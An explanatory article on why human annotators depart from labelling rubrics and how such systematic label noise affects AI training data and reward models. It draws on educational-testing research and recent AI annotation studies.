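# When annotators follow their own standards instead of the rubric: a source of label noise that is hard to detect

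## What is a labelling rubric, and what does it mean to depart from one?

A labelling rubric is a written set of criteria, levels and rules for judging pieces of data. The people who apply it are annotators (research on educational testing calls them raters), each thing they judge is an item, and the judgement they record is a label. Companies and researchers who build AI systems need large numbers of labels. They use some to train models to recognise, for example, a good answer or a hateful comment, and others as an answer key to measure how well a finished model performs.

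Labels are often wrong. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) list estimated error rates for some widely used datasets: 5.8% for ImageNet (images), 23.9% for TACRED (relation extraction), and up to 30% for GoEmotions (emotions in text). Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, criticise machine learning researchers for commonly treating all such error as noise without examining where it came from. The origin matters because some errors are systematic. An annotator may read and understand the rubric but still judge by what they themselves think important. Their labels are then biased in a consistent direction, and a model can learn that bias.

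### Scores and comparisons

Rubrics range in length from a single crowdworker's screen to a full manual. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example. For 282 questions that patients and relatives had put to a pancreatic cancer helpline, oncology fellows (doctors training as cancer specialists) produced 3,130 criteria for judging a model's answers, with AI tools to help edit. An answer gets all of a criterion's points or none. More important criteria carry more points, and some subtract points for misleading content. The answer's score is the points it earns as a percentage of the points available. Many projects need only a pass or a fail, which amounts to applying a cut-off to a score.

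An item's target label is the label the rubric gives it when applied correctly. Klie and colleagues similarly define labels as accurate if they adhere to the guidelines and the desired outcome. Even a poor rubric has target labels, so an annotator can have a good reason for choosing a different label. Whether every departure is an error is a separate question.

The other common format is the pairwise preference, in which an annotator sees two items side by side and picks the better one. Google tests changes to its search engine this way. A rater compares results from the current version with results from a proposed improvement, judging both against written guidelines. For language models, the items are two answers to the same request. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes scales that run from "A much better" to "B much better", though developers usually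 reduce the rating to a choice between A and B before training on it.

A comparison yields one overall verdict, so the record does not show which feature of the answer decided it. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged the same kinds of output by rubric and by preference, and tended to prefer the higher-quality ones. The researchers then reversed which answer was longer in 300 matched pairs and had annotators judge again. They estimated that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for better outputs was associated with length.

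### From preferences to a reward model

Pairwise preferences matter because developers use them to train reward models. A reward model is a model that learns from human judgements to score outputs, and its scores then serve as the training signal for another model. The usual design, as Lambert sets it out, takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns a request and an answer into a single number, $r$. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

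$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. For each pair, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Adjusting the model to reduce the total penalty makes its scores agree more closely with the annotators' choices.

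That calculation does not use the rubric. The reward model receives only the annotator's choice between answers, and Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional crowdworkers who are told which preferences to apply "follow the instructions or their innate values".

### Agreement and noise

Project managers rarely have a target label for every item, so they often check quality by giving the same items to several annotators and counting how often the labels match. The raw percentage flatters them. Two annotators who each pass 90% of items without reading any will still agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 for joint passes plus 0.1 × 0.1 for joint fails). Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

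$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the pair above agree on 90% of items, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative values mean less than chance. Zhao and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.518 between two oncology fellows who independently applied 424 of the *PanCanBench* criteria. So even specialists applying a detailed rubric with yes-or-no criteria may reach only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

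Kappa measures how much annotators disagree, but not whether their disagreements follow a pattern. Distinguishing random from systematic noise helps describe that pattern. Random noise consists of errors unrelated to the item's content. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator who, through tiredness or distraction, marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is as true on one occasion and false on another. Systematic noise consists of errors that depend on features of the item, as when an annotator always fails answers written in broken English, whatever they say.

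*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of label error: those that are completely random, those whose probability depends on the item's true class, and those whose probability also depends on the item's features. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) expresses the third kind by making the error rate a function of the item, $\rho(x)$, instead of a constant. Machine learning theorists often attribute variation in $\rho(x)$ to difficulty, since a blurred scan is harder to read than a sharp one. But an easy item can also be mislabelled if the annotator is looking at the wrong thing.

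### A simple model of an annotator

A little algebra shows how that happens. Describe each item $x$ by a list of features $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_K$, such as how accurate, complete or friendly an answer is. The rubric gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

$$S(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_Kx_K$$

The item passes if $S(x)$ reaches a cut-off. A feature that the rubric ignores has weight zero. An annotator forms a score in the same way, but with weights $v$ that may differ from the rubric's, plus two further terms:

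$$A(x) = v_1x_1 + v_2x_2 + \cdots + v_Kx_K + b + e$$

The term $b$ is the annotator's leniency, positive for a generous marker and negative for a severe one. The term $e$ is random error, which takes a fresh value at every judgement. Subtracting the rubric's score from the annotator's leaves the error:

$$A(x) - S(x) = (v_1 - w_1)x_1 + \cdots + (v_K - w_K)x_K + b + e$$

Leniency adds the same amount to every item's score, so it changes a label only when the rubric's score is close to the cut-off, and always in the same direction. Random error does not depend on the item. When an annotator weights features differently from the rubric, the error depends on the item's features, because each difference in weight is multiplied by a feature's value. The error is large on items with a lot of what the annotator overvalues, goes in the opposite direction on items with a lot of what they undervalue,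 and disappears where the two cancel. Two annotators with the same overall error rate can therefore mislabel entirely different items.

In a pairwise comparison, the annotator in effect subtracts one answer's score from the other's. Leniency cancels out because it raises both scores equally. Switching from scores to preferences therefore corrects for an annotator who is too generous, but not for one who weights the criteria wrongly and so judges the wrong quality.

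*ABC-Align* (2026) uses nearly the same construction in a simulation. The true score is a weighted sum of 20 features, a biased teacher scores with weights shifted in a fixed direction, and ordinary annotator noise is a separate random term. The further the weights shift, the more of the teacher's labels disagree with the true ones. Chew and colleagues' model is broader. Besides an annotator's stable tendency and passing lapses, it includes terms for the difficulty of the item and for how a particular annotator interprets a particular item. Differing weights are one possible source of that last term.

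*Autorubric* (2026) includes a small test of how well a weighted sum describes real grading. Its dataset of graded student answers recorded which criteria each answer met and the total mark, but not the points per criterion, so the researchers inferred the points by regression. For three of the four questions, the inferred weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. For the fourth, they explained 54%, partly because 13 students had received full marks with every criterion marked as unmet. The graders had judged those answers as a whole instead of going through the criteria. A weighted sum thus works well when graders go criterion by criterion, but it is still a simplification and handles some rules badly, such as a rule that one dangerous omission fails an answer whatever its other merits.

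A rubric's weights can decide which answer scores higher, even when every criterion is sensible. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a toy example in which all the criteria have equal weight. An answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France scores lower than one that names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing.

People disagree about how much weight each criterion in a rubric should get. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. Across 48 rubrics the average correlation was only 0.195. In 10 of them it was negative, meaning that the rubric tended to give more credit for criteria the panel thought less necessary. This shows that annotators who relied on their own sense of importance would often depart from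 the rubric's weights. It does not show that they would ignore those weights if told to apply them, because the panel members were rating criteria, not labelling items.

### Four ways to depart from a rubric

Suppose a patient asks how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day, and a model replies, "Four grams. Do not exceed it." Under the rubric, annotators should pass an answer if every medical statement in it is correct, regardless of omissions or tone, so the target label is a pass. An annotator can depart from this rubric in four ways.

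A slip is a failure of execution, such as when an annotator judges an answer correct but clicks "fail" by accident. If they were shown the label later, they would change it immediately.

In a misreading, the annotator tries to apply the rubric but gets it wrong. They overlook the line about omissions and fail the answer because it does not mention liver damage. They will do the same to every other terse answer until someone points out the line.

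Gap-filling happens when the rubric doesn't settle a case. For example, the patient may live in a country whose official limit is lower, and the rubric may not say which country's guidance applies. The annotator then has to use their own judgement, and two careful annotators may well choose differently. Klie and colleagues treat it as normal in labelling projects for guidelines to turn out to be ambiguous, or not to cover something in the data, and for managers to revise them.

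Substitution means judging by one's own criteria or weights instead of the rubric's. An annotator might know that four grams is correct and have read that tone does not count, but still fail the answer because they think a worried patient deserves kinder words. This need not be deliberate, since the coldness of the reply may affect how they judge the whole answer.

Slips mostly produce random noise, while misreading and substitution produce systematic noise and can look identical from the labels alone. They differ in whether the annotator understood the rule, so an explanation may correct a misreading but not a substitution. Whether an annotator is substituting or filling a gap depends on the rubric's text, and real rubrics can make it hard to tell. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) for search raters prohibit ratings based on a rater's "personal opinions", tastes, religion or politics.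 The next sentence of the guidelines tells raters to use their best judgement and represent the cultural standards of the place they rate for. Raters must therefore work out for themselves whether they are filling a gap or breaking the rule against personal opinions.

### A running example

A rubric for labelling 1,000 answers to medical questions might pass the accurate ones and fail the inaccurate ones, regardless of tone. Suppose accuracy and warmth usually go together, with 450 answers accurate and warm and 450 inaccurate and cold. Another 50 are accurate but cold, and 50 are inaccurate but warm. For an annotator who cares about tone, those last 100 are conflict items, meaning items on which the rubric and the annotator's own standard give different labels.

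Three annotators label the whole set. The faithful annotator follows the rubric and makes no mistakes. The tone annotator passes every warm answer and fails every cold one. The careless annotator follows the rubric but flips 10% of the labels at random.

In the model, let $x_1$ be 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one, let $x_2$ be 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a cold one, and set the cut-off at one half. The rubric's weights are 1 and 0. The tone annotator's weights are 0 and 1, with no leniency and no random error, so their error is $x_2 - x_1$. This is 0 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, −1 for an accurate, cold answer and +1 for an inaccurate, warm one. The careless annotator uses the rubric's weights, and all of their error comes from the random term $e$.

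| Answers | Number | Target label | Errors by the tone annotator | Expected errors by the careless annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and warm | 450 | Pass | 0 | 45 |
| Inaccurate and cold | 450 | Fail | 0 | 45 |
| Accurate and cold | 50 | Pass | 50 | 5 |
| Inaccurate and warm | 50 | Fail | 50 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 pass, 500 fail | 100 | 100 |

The tone annotator mislabels exactly 100 answers, and the careless annotator mislabels about 100, give or take about ten by chance. All of the tone annotator's errors are on answers where accuracy and warmth conflict, while about 90 of the careless annotator's errors are on answers where they agree.

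## Why do annotators put their own standards in place of the rubric?

The labels alone don't show why the tone annotator in the example judges every answer by its warmth. The annotator may think kindness matters more than accuracy, may be unable to check the medical claims, or may have noticed that tone is quicker to judge. Most of the evidence on these causes comes from educational testing, where researchers have interviewed raters, recorded them thinking aloud and inferred their priorities from their scores. Some of the clearest examples involve experienced raters who were trying hard to apply the scale they were given.

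### An impression first, the rubric afterwards

In *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, Lumley (2002) studied four raters of the Special Test of English Proficiency, which the Australian government used in immigration decisions. Raters scored each text from 0 to 5 in four categories: task fulfilment and appropriacy, conventions of presentation (such as spelling and punctuation), cohesion and organisation, and grammatical control. Lumley chose raters who had taught English as a second language for at least ten years, had rated this test for at least two, and had proved consistently reliable. They scored 24 texts in the normal way and then another 24 while thinking aloud.

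On the second set, the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.71 to 0.91, where 1 would mean that two raters' scores rose and fell exactly together. Of the 3,747 comments the raters made while scoring, 3,335 (89%) were explicitly about features in the scale. From these figures alone, a manager would probably conclude that the scale was working.

In the recordings, raters first read a text through and formed an impression of it. They then scored the four categories one at a time, going back and forth between the text and the scale, and sometimes reviewed the scores at the end. When their impression and the scale's wording pointed to different scores, they had to reconcile the two, and they sometimes went with their impression.

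One text was very short but did what the task asked. Rater 3 began with task fulfilment, read out the description of level 4 and found that the text more or less matched it, but she still felt the text did not have enough in it for a 4. She put off the decision and considered taking a mark off for cohesion instead, though she could not think of a good reason to. She then lowered the mark for presentation from 4 to 3 because of "a couple of spelling errors", a reason that Lumley thought looked like a feeble pretext. The text ended up with two 4s and two 3s. The scale does not mention length, but in Lumley's view it influenced every score she gave.

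Most of this is substitution, since brevity has no bearing on spelling. A mark off for "task fulfilment" might count as gap-filling, because that category arguably leaves open how much a candidate has to write. In the weighted-sum model, length has a weight of zero in the scale, but the rater gave it a positive weight and recorded the difference under another heading.

Lumley concludes that raters use the scale's wording mainly to justify their decisions. Having to justify a score can also lead raters to add a criterion. Three of the raters remarked on texts that lacked linking words, in one case even though the rater thought the ideas flowed perfectly well without them. The scale mentioned cohesive devices but gave no guidance on scoring a text that was cohesive without them. Lumley suggests that raters who must defend a mark for cohesion look for features that are easy to point to, such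 as conjunctions. This is gap-filling, because the raters were working out how to apply a vague category.

Lumley's study does not show how often any of this happens. Lumley picked texts whose scores a statistical model had flagged as unexpected, because raters would have more to say about them. Ordinary texts probably cause less trouble. Thinking aloud also captures only what people can put into words, and Lumley doubts that anyone can be sure which of many influences decided a given score.

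For more than a century, psychologists have discussed the halo effect, in which an overall opinion colours judgements of separate qualities. Saal (1980) mentions a 1920 discussion by Thorndike and describes work by Rugg in 1922, which found that averaging several people's judgements gave more accurate ratings. Rugg thought a single rating was inadequate because of the rater's general attitude towards the person being rated. Averaging helps with this only if the raters' attitudes differ.

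Gardiner (2004), in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments*, describes a similar complaint about essay marking, that raters who give a single overall mark read hastily and let their first impression decide the mark. Separate categories do not remove the problem, since Lumley's raters still had it even though they gave four separate marks and reread passages as they went.

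### Gaps filled from habit

People who grade without a rubric can show what annotators use to fill the gaps in one. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers gave them no common rubric because they wanted to see how opinions differed in what they called "uncontrolled grading".

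The readers disagreed so much that 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in another's.

These readers had no rubric, so there were no target labels and none of them was substituting their own standards. Their disagreements show the range of standards that educated people have before anyone gives them instructions. Diederich and colleagues found a core of agreement on general merit, along with five "schools of thought" that differed in whether readers cared most about ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording. More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or from preferences peculiar to one reader. Such individual preferences are not random noise, because a reader may apply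 them as consistently as those that a whole school shares.

A reader's profession was a poor guide to their standards. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another. *Weighting Patterns and Rater Variability* (Cai, 2012) reviewed later research on language tests and also found that professional background had little effect on what raters focused on. Raters' native language seemed to matter, but its effect varied between studies. A project manager therefore cannot safely predict an annotator's standards from a CV.

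Raters' personal history may be more informative. Cai describes work by Erdosy in which four raters scored 60 essays without a rubric. One commented mostly on language, another mostly on ideas and rhetoric, and the other two divided their comments about equally. Erdosy argues in *The Influence of Prior Experience on the Construction of Scoring Criteria* that explaining such differences requires studying how raters construct their criteria and how earlier experience influences that process. Davis (2014) calls the resulting standards a rater's "native scoring criteria". In Davis's study, 20 experienced English teachers used these criteria and some previously scored examples to mark recordings from a speaking test before they had any training.

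Giving people a rubric narrows the room for such habits but does not eliminate it. One of the tasks in Lumley's study asked candidates to enter a competition by describing the house they would like to win. Some explained why they deserved to win a house instead. Their English was perfectly understandable, but was the answer relevant? The category of task fulfilment covered relevance, clarity and vocabulary together, with one score for all three. Its description of level 1 was a text either "entirely inappropriate" to the context or mostly incomprehensible. The scale did not explain how to score a text that was clear but off the point. The four raters handled two such texts quite differently:

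| Rater | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant, scored 1 | Irrelevant, scored 1 |
| 2 | Irrelevant, scored 2 | Irrelevant but longer, scored 3 |
| 3 | No objection to relevance, concerned about clarity | No objection to relevance, concerned about clarity |
| 4 | No objection to relevance | Irrelevant, scored 2 |

The scale had no rule for combining relevance and clarity, so raters who decided how to do it were filling a gap. But the test developers had noticed that relevance could cause trouble. They had discussed it in training and given raters extra guidelines that encouraged a tolerant view, so some of these scores are harder to excuse as gap-filling.

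A case from AI labelling has the same ambiguity. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper, proposes having a model apply explicit rules. It describes an experiment in which annotators ranked possible replies to users who had raised self-harm. Some annotators favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions.

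Mu and colleagues use the case to illustrate what can happen when instructions leave too much open and annotators have to rely on their own biases. On that account, the annotators were gap-filling. They needed some way to choose between sympathetic replies, and a reply with a phone number looks more useful than one without. It may well be more useful to a user in the United States. The conflict items are the conversations with users elsewhere, and an annotator who pictures every user as American will not notice the conflict. If the instructions had told annotators to consider where the user lived, the same rankings would have been a misreading or a substitution.

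More detailed instructions might not have prevented this. For the human-labelled safety data in the same paper, OpenAI used annotators who had worked on similar prompts for several months. Under their guidelines, for example, a perfect refusal scored 7, an excessively wordy one scored less, and a reply with disallowed content scored 1. An annotator could follow all of those rules and still have to decide for themselves whether a phone number was useful.

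### Thinking that the rubric is wrong

Rater 2's marking of the second house text is harder to describe as filling a gap in the rubric. She looked up the extra guidelines and her training notes, and read out that a text was acceptable as long as it had something to do with the topic. She accepted that this one did, but marked it down because she thought it did not have enough to do with the topic. She also muttered that she did not like the criterion.

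The guidelines let raters penalise wholly or largely irrelevant answers only if candidates seemed to have learned them in advance, and she had already remarked that this answer did not seem to be one of them. She had the rule in front of her but applied a stricter one, which is the clearest case of substitution in the study. She then settled on a 3 by comparing the text with the previous one, whose writer had "hardly" written anything and had received a 2.

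Rater 1 did almost the opposite. She felt that a 1 was rather harsh for the same text and that it should probably be a 2, but she went back to the words "entirely inappropriate" and gave it a 1. She put the scale's wording ahead of her own standard, yet her score was even further from the tolerant view that the test developers wanted. Annotators can miss the target label by taking one line of a rubric too literally, and urging them to suppress their own opinions would make that worse.

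In a 2008 study summarised by Cai, Thomas Eckes asked 64 trained raters of TestDaF, a standardised test of German as a foreign language, how important they considered each of nine criteria, including fluency, structure, argumentation, vocabulary and correctness. The raters answered on a four-point scale. Eckes grouped those with similar answers and arrived at six types. Only one type, for instance, considered vocabulary and syntax important.

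The 64 raters had different priorities even though all of them had trained for the same test. The number of types is less certain. Cai points out that one of the six types contained a single rater, and that the grouping may partly reflect chance because the sample was so small. The answers also show only what raters believed, not whether they departed from the rubric.

Cai's own study links raters' priorities to their scores. The participants were 126 college teachers in China who had been raters for a national test of spoken English. Each judged the overall proficiency of 120 imaginary test-takers from computer-generated profiles of their strengths and weaknesses. This method is a practical way to estimate the weights $v$ in the model of an annotator. If two profiles differ only by one point in pronunciation, the difference between a rater's overall marks for them shows how much that rater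 values pronunciation. With 120 varied profiles, regression can estimate all of a rater's weights together.

Some raters gave most weight to form, such as pronunciation and grammar, some to content, and some balanced the two. Because the task called for an overall judgement of each profile, they had to decide how much each quality should count. Their weights are therefore better evidence of the standards raters would use where a rubric leaves a gap than of raters replacing a rubric's standards with their own.

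Cai then examined real scores by 33 raters, including all three types. Form-oriented raters were the most severe overall and content-oriented raters the most lenient. Form-oriented raters were unexpectedly severe on pronunciation and intonation but unexpectedly lenient on grammar and vocabulary, which are also matters of form. Content-oriented raters were unexpectedly lenient on the discussion task and unexpectedly severe on grammar and vocabulary. Raters' priorities were therefore related to how they scored, but they were not reliably stricter on the criteria they cared about.

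Cai also had 21 of the raters score five real test-takers and explain their marks. Form-oriented raters were the most strongly influenced by pronunciation and intonation when judging other qualities, while content-oriented raters did the most to correct for that influence. Raters' convictions and first impressions may therefore reinforce each other, with raters noticing early what they already care about and letting it affect how they judge the rest.

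### Being unable to judge what the rubric asks for

Some annotators are willing to apply a criterion but don't know how. The Occupational English Test assesses the English of health professionals who trained abroad. In *‘I will go to my grave fighting for grammar’*, Knoch, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed criteria for the test's writing section that reflected what matters in the health professions. They then had 15 raters with a background in language, not medicine, apply the criteria to writing samples, and interviewed each rater.

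The statistical properties of the scores were generally satisfactory, but in interviews some raters felt they could not apply the scale with confidence because they lacked medical knowledge. For example, if a doctor's letter leaves out a detail about a patient, a language teacher may not know whether another doctor would need it.

It is unclear whether this led the raters to substitute their own standards for the rubric's. Despite their low confidence, they may have been better at the task than they thought. Satisfactory statistics do not prove that they were accurate, because language teachers who are all unsure about the medicine could still agree by falling back on the quality of the English. That would in effect be substitution, though not on principle. The difficulty that Knoch and colleagues report is a lack of knowledge, although the paper's title sounds like a statement of principle.

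The same thing could easily happen in the running example. An annotator who does not know the safe dose of paracetamol has to look it up before applying a rubric about accuracy. But they can see at once whether an answer is warm, well organised and free of spelling mistakes. If they rely on those qualities, they produce the same labels as the tone annotator, even if they don't care about tone. Telling them that tone does not count won't help much, because they still cannot judge accuracy.

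### Paying more attention to some criteria

Even a competent annotator who agrees with every criterion may not consider all of them equally. *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols* summarises a series of think-aloud studies of essay raters. Raters who differed in how well they agreed with others also differed in which aspects of an essay they considered and how they made their decisions. This correlation does not establish whether attention to the wrong things causes disagreement.

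In *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition*, Ballard (2017) tested experimentally whether the order of a rubric's categories influences raters' attention. Thirty-one novice raters trained on a rubric and scored 20 essays with it. Five weeks later, they trained on a version with the same content but the categories in reverse order, and scored the same essays again. If raters' standards were entirely their own, reversing the categories should not have changed them. Ballard randomly assigned which version each rater used first and tracked the raters' eye movements as they worked.

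A category's position in the rubric affected how important raters thought it was, how much of its wording they remembered, how much attention they paid to it and how severely they scored it. The effect was strongest for categories at the far left and far right, but its strength also depended on the category itself.

Some of the weights that Ballard's raters used came from the layout of the page, which complicates the idea of an annotator's "own" standard. The raters were novices, and people with firmer habits might be less affected by layout. Still, raters are supposed to give equal attention to each criterion in a rubric of this kind, and uneven attention can change the weights without anyone choosing to. The result counts as substitution, but asking annotators whether they agree with the rubric would not uncover it, because they may agree with it completely.

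### Effort and pay

Checking whether a medical answer is accurate takes longer than noticing whether it is warm. If an accuracy check takes five minutes and a judgement of tone takes thirty seconds, an annotator paid a fixed amount per answer can earn ten times as much per hour by judging tone. In the running example, they would still get 900 of the 1,000 labels right. The incentive to take this shortcut is strongest when the quality that is easier to judge usually accompanies the one the rubric specifies.

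That is an argument from incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it. More effort may not always bring annotators closer to the rubric. Lumley recounts Charney's 1984 argument that raters must read quickly and superficially to agree, because a thoughtful response to a text draws on each reader's own ideas about writing. Huot found in 1993 that careful reading does not necessarily have this effect. The two positions may be compatible, since effort can go into different things. Checking each claim against the rubric is likely to bring an annotator closer to the target label, while reflecting on what makes an answer good may well move them further away.

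Following a rubric's procedures takes time too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a benchmark for testing whether AI systems can judge if other AI systems met a requirement. For coding tasks, the human annotators had to inspect the complete record of a system's actions, including its messages, tool calls and tool outputs. If a requirement was ambiguous, they had to flag the item for clarification instead of guessing. The work took about 500 hours, which the researchers value at roughly $24,500, based on a reference rate of $49 an hour for skilled technical annotators.

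These figures give an idea of what careful labelling costs, but the researchers did not compare different rates of pay, so the figures do not show whether paying more makes annotators follow a rubric more closely. The method of payment may matter as much as the amount. An annotator paid per completed label loses money by stopping to flag an ambiguous item, and so has a reason to guess instead, while an annotator paid by the hour does not.

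## When is a departure from the rubric an error?

In Lumley's study, Rater 2 applied a stricter standard of relevance than her guidelines allowed. The test's developers had already decided how tolerant raters should be, so her score was wrong. If they had wanted to learn what experienced teachers consider relevant, the same score would have been useful. Researchers disagree about how many AI labelling projects should be collecting such opinions, and so about how much disagreement between annotators is noise.

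### One standard or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes a dataset can serve. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one belief, set out in the project's guidelines. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own judgement, and the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

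Röttger and colleagues think people hold many valid beliefs about hate speech, and that a prescriptive project may still pick one of them to encode. An annotator in such a project can therefore make an error even when the opinion behind it is valid. Some later work, such as *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026), describes the prescriptive view as assuming that each item has a single correct label, which is a stronger assumption than Röttger and colleagues make.

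In the running example, the tone annotator fails an accurate but cold answer. That is an error if the rubric counts only accuracy. If the project had instead asked annotators whether they would be happy to receive the answer, the same "fail" would be a valid response, and a manager who changed it would be falsifying the survey.

Disagreement also means different things under the two approaches. In a prescriptive project, it shows that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, and the labels or the guidelines need to be fixed. In a descriptive project, it may reflect a real difference of belief or a mere mistake, and there is no target label to tell them apart. Agreement statistics then measure, at best, how subjective the task is. Descriptive labelling also requires many annotators, since a fair picture of public opinion on a single item can take dozens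 or hundreds. One toxicity study that Röttger and colleagues cite used 641 annotators for only 15 examples.

The same written policy can serve either purpose. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a platform that prohibits "dehumanizing" posts. Many platforms treat their policies as settling every case, so a post that divides raters is hard to judge but still has a right answer, and the raters in the minority are mistaken. A platform could also treat its policy as general guidance. In that case, a post that 60% of raters call dehumanizing is somewhat dehumanizing, one that 90% call dehumanizing is very much so, and the raters who disagree with the majority are not mistaken.

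This choice affects how a company should test a model. For the second view, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the results. A model scores 0.6 if it flags the 60% post and 0.4 if it leaves the post alone, so leaving it alone lowers the score by 0.2. On the 90% post, the same mistake lowers the score by 0.8. If the model were scored against the majority vote, either mistake would lower the score by a full point.

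### The case for keeping disagreement

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They separate this "human label variation" from errors such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button.

One example comes from a task that researchers once considered objective. A hundred annotators had to decide whether the statement that technological advances generally come in waves implies that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two thought it did, 17 thought it left the matter open, and one saw a contradiction. The 17 had a reasonable case, because what is generally true of technology may not be true of electronics. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study of the same kind of task by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that disagreement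 persisted as they collected more ratings and that noise alone could not explain it.

Preference data raises the same issue. A 2025 analysis by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error. Annotators may value accuracy, brevity, empathy or tone differently, and Xu and colleagues regard these differences as expressions of human values. They want developers to recruit annotators as carefully as good surveys recruit respondents and to publish each annotator's labels. When developers must make a single decision, they suggest recording the other views alongside it, as courts do with dissenting opinions.

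If the instructions gave empathy no weight, an annotator who counts it is replacing the rubric's standard with their own, even if the reason is humane. A difference in weighting is an error unless the instructions left the weights open.

Pursuing agreement for its own sake can also do harm. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting annotators to agree, and succeeded, but they ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime show full of fights. On this account, the annotators did nothing wrong, but the coding scheme no longer measured what viewers mean by violence.

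Kraus and Kroll conclude that disagreement among annotators is noise when the task is counting words, but a signal worth keeping when annotators need their own background and beliefs to do the task, as in identifying sexist language. This is sensible advice for a team that wants its model to reflect its users' views, but not for a company with a detailed policy on sexist language, which needs annotators to apply the policy however subjective the topic is.

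Projects often mix annotators' own opinions with applications of the rubric without noticing. Röttger and colleagues argue that such a dataset has no clear use, because it neither captures an interpretable range of beliefs nor applies one belief consistently. Suppose 100 annotators judge the accurate, cold answer. Fifty follow the rubric and all pass the answer, while the other 50 give their own opinion and 20 of them pass it. The overall pass rate is 70%, which is wrong as a survey result because only 40% of those who gave an opinion approved of the answer. As an application of the rubric, the labels contain 30 errors. Publishing all 100 labels would not solve the problem unless the project also recorded which question each annotator was answering.

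Annotators' explanations might reveal whether a departure is an error or legitimate variation. Xu and colleagues find that explanations help, but accept that the two remain difficult to tell apart in practice.

### Three roles for an annotator

The labels "prescriptive" and "descriptive" do not settle whose judgment should prevail when an annotator and a project's designers disagree. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) approaches this question by describing three roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

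In the first, extension, annotators stand in for the designers and judge cases that the designers have no time to judge. Annotators who disagree with the rubric should put their own view aside, and if they don't, the designers have no reason to let their judgments stand. Coyne's main example is the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they selected annotators partly for how often the annotators agreed with them.

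In the second role, annotators provide evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about what a community believes. A knowledgeable annotator's disagreement then gives designers a reason to reconsider, and Coyne thinks ignoring it would be irrational.

In the third role, authority, annotators have some right to decide how a model should behave because they represent the public, much as a jury does. This right depends on their independence, which designers destroy if they remove annotators for disagreeing with them. Coyne finds it implausible that a single annotator has this authority, so the tone annotator could not claim it alone.

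Coyne recommends different roles for different questions:

| Role | Coyne's example | What designers should do when an annotator disagrees with them |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should a model sound excited or neutral? | Overrule the annotator |
| Evidence about facts | Is a model's statement about a medication dose correct? | Find out who is right |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | Count the label as one response to a survey |
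| Authority | Should a model take a position on who won the 2020 US election? | Treat the group's decision as binding, within limits |

A single task may involve several of these questions, so Coyne suggests splitting it up and collecting labels for each part separately. In the running example, judging an answer's accuracy requires evidence, while the designers decide how much tone matters. The tone annotator's departures from the rubric are errors on both questions, because the annotator's labels provide no evidence about accuracy and the designers have already decided that tone does not count.

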